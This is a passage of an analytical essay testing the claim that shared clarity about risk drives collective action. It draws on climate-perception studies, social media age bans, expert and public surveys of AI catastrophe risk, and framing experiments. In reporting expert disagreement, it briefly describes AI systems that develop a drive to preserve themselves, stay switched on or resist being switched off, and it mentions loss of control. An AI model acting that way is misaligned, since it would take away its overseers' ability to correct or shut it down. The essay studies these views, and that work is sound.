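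A majority was willing in 114 of the countries, but in 110 most people thought that the willing were a minority. In *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, Evans (2024) interviewed the four economists about the reasons for this error. They suggested that the media had given a small number of sceptics too much attention, and that people may mistake slow progress for a lack of commitment among their neighbours. They consider the error harmful because most people are "conditional cooperators" who, like players in an assurance game, contribute more when they believe that others will. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* suggests that a similar misperception may help to explain why the United States went so long without a major national climate policy.

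This is the best field evidence that common knowledge can be missing where understanding is widespread. It also lets Harris defend his fourth step, since he could say that climate change never met that step's condition because everyone knew about the problem without knowing that everyone else did.

However, some of the gap may be an ordinary error of estimation. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys of more than 5,000 Germans and Americans in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues found that people overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. German data in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues) and American data in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues,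 2024) mostly fit that pattern.

| Share of people who… | Actual | Typical guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| think Americans should try to fight global warming | 79% | 61% | Andre and colleagues |
| would give 1% of their income (125 countries) | 69% | 43% | Global Climate Change Survey |
| want a tax on aviation fuel (Germany) | 60% | 53% | Barnfield and colleagues |
| want a carbon tax on all goods and services (Germany) | 41% | 47% | Barnfield and colleagues |
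| say they would give 1% of their income to the charity WWF | 37% | 34% | Milligan |
| want to ban new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 (Germany) | 28% | 33% | Barnfield and colleagues |
| actually gave 1% of their income to WWF | 4% | 23% | Milligan |

Drift towards the middle cannot explain the whole 26-point gap, because it could pull a guess down from 69 percent towards 50, but not past 50 to 43. The global survey also found underestimates in every country, including the 11 where no majority was willing to give, where drift should have pushed guesses up. People do seem too pessimistic about one another, though by less than 26 points.

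The last row of the table is more troubling for campaigners. In the study by Tiede and colleagues, 37 percent of people said they were willing to make a donation, but only 4 percent did when given the chance. Respondents thought that 23 percent had. Full common knowledge would therefore include the discouraging fact that fewer people donate than respondents believed.

### Telling people that others care

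If pessimism about others holds people back, correcting it should make them do more. The first large test was promising. In April 2021 Andre and colleagues asked 6,000 American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen few. Participants who first learned that 62 percent of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 more than those given no such information, and participants who first learned that 79 percent think Americans should try gave $16 more. These were increases of about 5 and 6 percent on an average of roughly $255. Both messages also raised support for climate policies, and they worked best on people who doubted that climate change was real or threatening.

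Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. When Tiede and colleagues told people that 68 percent of others were willing to donate, more of them said they were willing too, but there was no clear effect on how much they gave. Just before the 2021 election, Barnfield and colleagues showed a page of poll results to half of a sample of 2,801 Germans. Two weeks later, their estimates of public support for climate policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the other half's, and about 8 points higher for a carbon tax among those who had started with the lowest estimates. Their own opinions and plans had not changed. At first they also thought parliament was slightly more likely to pass climate laws, but this effect had disappeared by the second survey. This was a weak test because the Germans' initial estimates were fairly accurate, which left little to correct.

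*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many others accept human-caused climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the actual figures was largely ineffective. They became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, and even that result was compatible with no effect.

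A correction can also backfire. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite told American Democrats and Republicans how many voters support a carbon tax, then gave them $10 to share with a group that lobbies for one. People who had underestimated support gave no more than before. People who had overestimated it gave less, perhaps because they did not want to be the "sucker" who pays while others hold back. The same information made participants willing to join a video discussion of climate policy for a smaller payment.

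Game theory offers a reason why learning that others agree might lead people to speak up but not to donate. Speaking up is risky mainly if others disagree, so learning that they agree removes the risk. A donation costs the same and does no more good when others also give. The evidence for this difference is thin, though. Galdikiene and colleagues note that the earlier American experiment, which did raise donations, had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to engage in political activism.

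All these experiments are also an incomplete test of common knowledge, because each participant read a figure in a survey and had no reason to think that the rest of the country had read it too. In Thomas and colleagues' butcher-and-baker experiment, participants cooperated far more after a loudspeaker announcement than after a private message, so a public event might have effects that these surveys could not.

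Governments are in a different position. They have met in public for more than thirty years to discuss a danger they formally recognised in a treaty, and each has heard the others describe it. If any group has common knowledge of climate change, it is the delegates at these summits, yet they still could not agree in Antalya. Something other than ignorance of what the others know must have stopped them, most likely free-riding and the interests of fossil fuel producers.

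### Did unclear thinking cause the harm from social media?

Harris told his TED audience that "a lack of clarity" about social media's downsides had led to a "totally preventable societal catastrophe". As evidence, he called today's young people the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. He blamed a business model that rewards companies for holding users' attention, and said its effects had been obvious to him by 2017.

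The companies also had some idea of the possible harm. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for most of the problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

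The slide reported what girls said about themselves, so it did not prove that Instagram caused harm. But it does show that people inside the company saw a possible danger more clearly than the public did, and they were best placed to act on it. They had a commercial reason not to, which is how Harris explains the products' design. If he is right, making the companies see more clearly would have changed little. Clarity could have helped only if parents and lawmakers had it too, because they could then have changed the incentives.

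Researchers still dispute whether the catastrophe happened as Harris describes it. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Other researchers find the link too weak to support that. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. A committee of the American National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population.

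A weak average link between time online and unhappiness could conceal severe harm to a few teenagers. It could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Haidt adds that studies of individuals miss harm to groups, since a girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of this problem among American college students, many of whom wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

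### Age limits without agreement on the science

Governments acted before researchers had settled this. In 2023 more than 40 American states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that it had designed its products to keep children hooked. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from designated platforms (International Bar Association's *Australia enforces social media ban for under-16s*). In March 2026 Brazil introduced a law that requires platforms to check users' ages and link under-16s' accounts to those of their parents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Britain announced plans for its own under-16 ban that June (ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026)).

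In *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 60 countries were formally considering restrictions and seven had put bans into effect. The European Commission has proposed an EU KIDS Act, which would ban social media for under-13s and restrict it for under-15s in all 27 member states.

Governments adopted these laws with far less scientific agreement than climate policy has had for decades, but the politics were easier. A government that protects its own children gets the whole benefit at home, whatever other countries do. Much of the cost falls on a handful of companies, most of them foreign. Parents can see the problem, or what they take to be the problem, at home. Perrino observes that nearly everyone agrees something must be done about children's safety online, and adds that a few governments also had political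 or national security motives.

So a widely shared belief was enough to produce laws while its accuracy was still in dispute. This is a problem for the view that action has to wait for clarity in the full sense, which includes being right. Shared alarm may be just as effective at producing action, and politicians may not be able to tell it apart from clarity.

Passing a law is also easier than changing what people do. More than 80 percent of Australian under-16s were still using social media accounts in the first few months of the ban. Few needed technical tricks, as only 7 percent of Australian children reported using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and some young people got past age checks by drawing on a moustache. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after the companies declined to comply. Perrino cites research suggesting that such limits need collective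 buy-in and that teenagers find it uncool to obey them. Australian teenagers could all know about the ban, and know that the others knew, without expecting any of them to log off.

### The missing alternative

A defender of Harris can reply that people saw what was wrong in both cases but had no shared picture of an acceptable alternative. Harris told The Great Simplification that people who feel overwhelmed by the risks "shut down", which is consistent with this reply.

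The summit in Antalya fits this reply quite well. A small group blocked any mention of fossil fuels. A larger group of countries then rejected a draft that omitted fossil fuels and made room for carbon capture instead, which might have allowed fossil fuel use to continue. All the countries accepted that emissions were a problem, but some pictured a future without fossil fuels, while others pictured one with cleaner fossil fuels.

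Recent emissions figures also suggest that alternatives matter. Global energy demand is still growing, but solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the increase, according to Global Carbon Budget, and countries on every continent are cutting emissions while their economies grow. Having alternatives on sale at a good price helped, but it is less clear that a shared understanding of the problem contributed much. A driver who buys an electric car because it is cheaper to run reduces emissions without having any view about the climate or other drivers' beliefs.

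People disagree more about how to fix social media than about whether it needs fixing. Bans are popular with politicians partly because they are easy to explain. Perrino finds that more governments prefer to make companies design safer services, as Canada's Safe Social Media Act would. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. A ban requires a 14-year-old to give up something her friends still have, while a design rule would change the service for all of them at once. The choice between these remedies resembles the one between pausing AI and redirecting it.

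If the reply is right, it is not enough to agree to look for an unknown path, as in Harris's fourth step. Governments have been in roughly that position on climate since 1992, and fossil fuel emissions have since grown by about two-thirds.

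## Surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI risk

Harris starts from the premise that people are confused about where AI leads, so they form no common judgment. Surveys can partly check this. By 2026 most Americans in both main parties thought AI was developing too fast, which is a common judgment of a kind. It is harder to tell whether this amounts to clarity, which requires an accurate understanding as well as a shared one, because experts disagree widely about the worst dangers.

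### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median, and a headline could accurately report either number.

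About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the survey, and roughly one in seven did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because many seemed to him to take an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstated the field's pessimism. Its organiser argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate the method, perhaps because an earlier write-up described it too briefly. Self-selection can change such numbers a lot. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent before the event began.

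Two newer projects define the danger more precisely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They gave one estimate for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world of rapid progress, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

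The other project is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, rating only the risks they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something that has no price, such as democracy.

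*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, adds a figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

| Source | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share of the risk | 2100 | Mean of about 3% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
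| LEAP experts, rapid progress | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, "dangerous capabilities" | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The estimates run from under 1 percent to 62 percent largely because they concern different events. A loss of just over $100 billion counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study. In LEAP, the same loss is a "major harm event", a category that also includes an accident with 50 deaths. For scale, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's experts give a one-in-four chance that the yearly figure will reach $93 billion by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

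The two panels are closer than they look in the table. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a much higher death threshold and a slightly shorter time frame. They were more pessimistic, but by far less than the twentyfold difference implied by a comparison with LEAP's 1 percent. Some of the remaining gap may come from reporting means instead of medians.

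The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate a combined figure. Some of the risks also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or under "weapons and cyberattacks".

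The experts thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures by companies and governments would help a good deal. Assuming such measures, they lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe to about 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from about 17 to 7 percent for competition between developers. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another a binding treaty.

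### Why the experts disagree

Some specialists differ much more than these averages do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (10 percent) answered.

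The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a five-point scale, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among AI safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

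Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining basic concepts. The finding would support Harris's case, since it suggests that experts who understood the arguments would worry more. But the causation may be the reverse, because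 people who already worry have more reason to read about safety. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could say that this gap in knowledge is the important one.

Disagreement about the speed of AI progress may explain much of the other disagreement about AI risk. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Two experts who accept both figures could give estimates that differ fivefold only because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

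LEAP's panellists also disagreed about how society would react. Some doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. In estimating the danger, they assumed that people would see it and act, which is close to what Harris is trying to prove. An expert who has watched governments respond to climate change might give a higher estimate for the same technology.

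The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found that most think AI governance is failing. Forty-six percent expected that only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected that dozens of states and other groups would be able to. The CFR suspects that the first group expects progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. The number of actors matters because the ozone and gene-editing cases suggest that restraint is easier to maintain among a few.

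The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report (January 2025), a review by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treated several harms as well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent and biased outputs. It reported that experts disagreed deeply about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. Surveys since then show much the same division.

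Epoch AI, a research institute, checked predictions of AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast on benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the forecasters had also given more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to take them seriously about what AI will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, since that also depends on how people use AI and how well they control it.

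*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could favour either policy because they consider that risk far too high. The figure also combines researchers who want a slower pace with those who want a halt.

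### A worried public in both parties

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, soon after several people in the AI industry had issued public warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

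Many Americans were already worried before the September warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent said the same. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether concern grew in between.

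Democrats and Republicans are less divided about AI than about most issues, but still far apart. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have, and this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

Judging by Annenberg's figures, many people seem to expect both benefits and harm from AI, which is not obviously the confusion that Tristan Harris attributes to the public. Fifty-seven percent thought AI would be good for medical research, but only 17 percent thought its overall effect on the United States over ten years would be positive, and 42 percent thought it would be negative. So at least about four in ten expected AI to be good for medical research without expecting its overall effect on the country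 to be positive.

People in other countries are often less worried than Americans. In a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center in spring 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across all the countries was 34 percent, and the figure for South Korea was 16 percent. If the race is between states, Harris's fourth step requires more than a worried American public.

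Tech Brew (2025) reported on a British survey that compared AI researchers with the public. Twenty-five percent of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, as did 20 percent of the public. Academic researchers were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

### Concern, knowledge and salience

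A person can be very worried about AI, know little about it and still care far more about the price of food, so pollsters need separate questions to measure worry, knowledge and priorities.

Most of the alarming headlines come from questions about concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reports similar worry in a newer poll.

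People seem much less alarmed when they have to give a probability for a defined event. Members of the public on LEAP's panel gave only a 35 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Anything that destroyed humanity would kill more than 50 people, yet more than half of Americans call the destruction of humanity likely. The 2050 deadline and the different samples may explain part of this inconsistency, but people who answer "somewhat likely" are probably also expressing unease more than estimating a probability.

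Wording can also raise estimates of risk. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, two-thirds of American adults put the chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" at 61 percent or more. The question covered only the case in which developers had not taken proper safety measures, and respondents could decide for themselves what "significant harm" meant.

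Pollsters have learned less about what the public knows. In Annenberg's survey, 78 percent said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67 percent had used it at least a few times in the past month. These figures show exposure to AI rather than knowledge of its risks. Someone who hears about AI mainly from chatbot advertisements would count as well informed on the first measure but might never have come across the idea of a system that resists being switched off.

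Comparing the public's forecasts with those of experts is a better test, at least where the experts broadly agree. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and its median superforecaster gave 70 percent, about twice the public's figure. By that standard, the public underestimates the danger of large AI accidents and attacks. Experts disagree too widely about extinction to provide a similar standard. If a campaign persuaded everyone to accept one figure for extinction, nobody could yet tell whether that shared belief was accurate.

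Salience is the importance people give an issue compared with other issues, so measuring it requires a ranking. AP-NORC's eight-in-ten figure does not provide one, because respondents could call human control, jobs, the environment and the economy all "very important". To learn which issues respondents would vote on, pollsters would have to ask them to choose between these concerns, or between AI and something like health care.

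In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about, and all of them also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The two rankings can differ widely. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. The experts broadly agreed that AI could do great harm but not about which harm to worry about first. Only 26.8 percent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 percent picked the centralisation of power, which came second.

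AI also entered the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, though largely through local issues. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, notes that data centres had become prominent in major races. Annenberg had found 49 percent of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area and 21 percent in favour. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill makes AI a more salient issue, even if she has no view about superintelligence. She could still help to restrain it, because governments can act on an issue that isn't the public's top concern, as they did on ozone in the 1980s.

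Job loss is also a more personal concern than extinction. In Annenberg's survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *The Terminator*, but he could actually picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

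SmarterArticles remarks that people tell pollsters AI may destroy humanity and then keep using it. In the YouGov poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Their fear may still be sincere, because someone who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on the race between developers. Drivers face the same free-riding problem with carbon emissions. Most people who want slower development want it to apply to everyone, and in September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

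### Officials who want regulation and feel uninformed

If collective action depends mainly on decision-makers, their beliefs matter more than the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out.

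| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The officials' support for regulation rose sharply, even though 52 percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and only 30 percent felt adequately informed. Many also answered "don't know" to questions about international matters, including 24 percent on the risk of a war between great powers. As with age limits on social media, officials were willing to back rules before they had full clarity.

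Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of most of AI's risks and benefits. They differed more over policy, with Democrats supporting a wider range of measures. This is some evidence against the idea that people who agree about the danger will agree on how to respond. Among the officials, 76 percent supported retraining for workers and 80 percent supported stricter data privacy rules, while 58 percent opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Officials who agreed that AI would eliminate jobs could still disagree about whether the government should pay people who lost them.

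Local officials rarely decide anything about frontier AI, and 57 percent of those surveyed did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people closer to national power. Most respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. A sizable minority feared that humans would lose control of AI, with very harmful consequences. These beliefs could encourage a race to develop AI as easily as they could encourage restraint.

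### What people expect of one another

Common knowledge depends on what people think others believe, but the main questions in the AP-NORC and Annenberg polls were about people's own views. The climate surveys suggest that the gap between the two could be large, since people underestimated how many others were willing to help. If Americans misjudge one another about AI in the same way, many of the 64 percent who think it is developing too fast may believe they are in a minority. But they may realise that others agree with them, since worry about AI crosses party lines and news organisations report on it constantly. A pollster could find out by asking respondents to guess what percentage of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

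Outsiders may find it even harder to know what AI researchers think. The survey that Tech Brew reported on found that researchers held a wide range of views, which its authors thought were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". People who hear only from company founders and their fiercest critics could easily conclude that researchers are split between enthusiasm and doom, though Field's respondents often held views in between.

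Restraint also requires people to expect others to act, and on this point the AP-NORC results look worse for Harris. Twenty-three percent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue. Theusch, the truck driver, is worried about AI and knows that other people are too, but he still expects it to develop unchecked. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

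Experts are less fatalistic about government action. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Panellists who expected restrictions to come later argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

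### Why correlations do not show that worry leads to action

If clarity produces agency, people who see the danger more clearly should be more willing to support restraint. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar pattern in a representative survey of Americans from 2023. People who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to.

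The survey was cross-sectional. It recorded what different people thought at one time, so it cannot show whether making people more worried would make them support a ban. The same pattern would also appear if dislike of large companies made people both fear AI and favour regulation, if people who already wanted regulation exaggerated the risk to justify it, or if politicians persuaded their admirers of both the risk and the need for regulation.

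The same problem affects Tech Brew's finding that respondents who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks in AI. Harris could cite this as evidence for his third step, in which a belief in inevitability weakens resistance. But people who look forward to AGI may be inclined to think that nothing can stop it, and working in the industry could encourage both attitudes.

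Repeating a survey helps only a little in showing whether clarity about AI risk affects support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT probably contributed to the rise in officials' support, but they cannot rule out the influence of other events that year. The release also showed officials what AI could do, led to many warnings in the news and made regulation a normal topic of discussion, and only some of these effects would count as greater clarity about AI risk.

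Surveys that return to the same people can show who changed their mind. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. But an expert who became more pessimistic between the two surveys might have been reacting to new models, new arguments or new colleagues. To isolate a message's effect, researchers must randomly assign who receives it.

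## Experiments on how AI risk is described

When researchers randomly choose who receives a warning, the people who receive it and those who don't have roughly similar earlier opinions and party loyalties, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the warning. Since 2024, several teams have run such experiments with headlines, articles and political speeches about AI. Their results help separate questions that the slogan "clarity generates agency" combines, because people can come to believe in a danger without wanting new laws, or want new laws without doing anything to get them.

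### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings think they distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read five about its immediate harms, and some read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

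The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall:

- In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points.
- In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run.
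- In the third, which was larger, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

Only the second result suggests distraction, and it did not appear again. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Campaigns about extinction probably don't make the public care less about biased algorithms.

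Survey participants can rate every danger highly, though, while a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the finding leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

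### Jobs, children and extinction

Hoes and Gilardi compared how worried people were, but campaigners also want to know which worry would get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times.

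The jobs framing scored highest, the children framing also scored very well, and existential risk scored lowest. The people who ran the test had no obvious reason to want this result, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. That makes the low score for existential risk more believable than it would be from a group that dismissed the risk.

The method only ranks the 18 messages against one another, so one would have come first even if none could have persuaded anyone to write to Congress. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly chosen one could greatly change the theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in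 the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, which make the result for jobs look less promising. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An accountant might find a message about automation more compelling than any other and respond by enrolling on a course rather than taking political action.

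Some of the messages about jobs and children appealed to consensus or to what other people were doing, and these did worse than messages that only described a risk. This suggests that, for a campaigner, saying "most people are worried about AI" is less effective than describing what there is to worry about. Like the climate experiments, though, this study did not test common knowledge.

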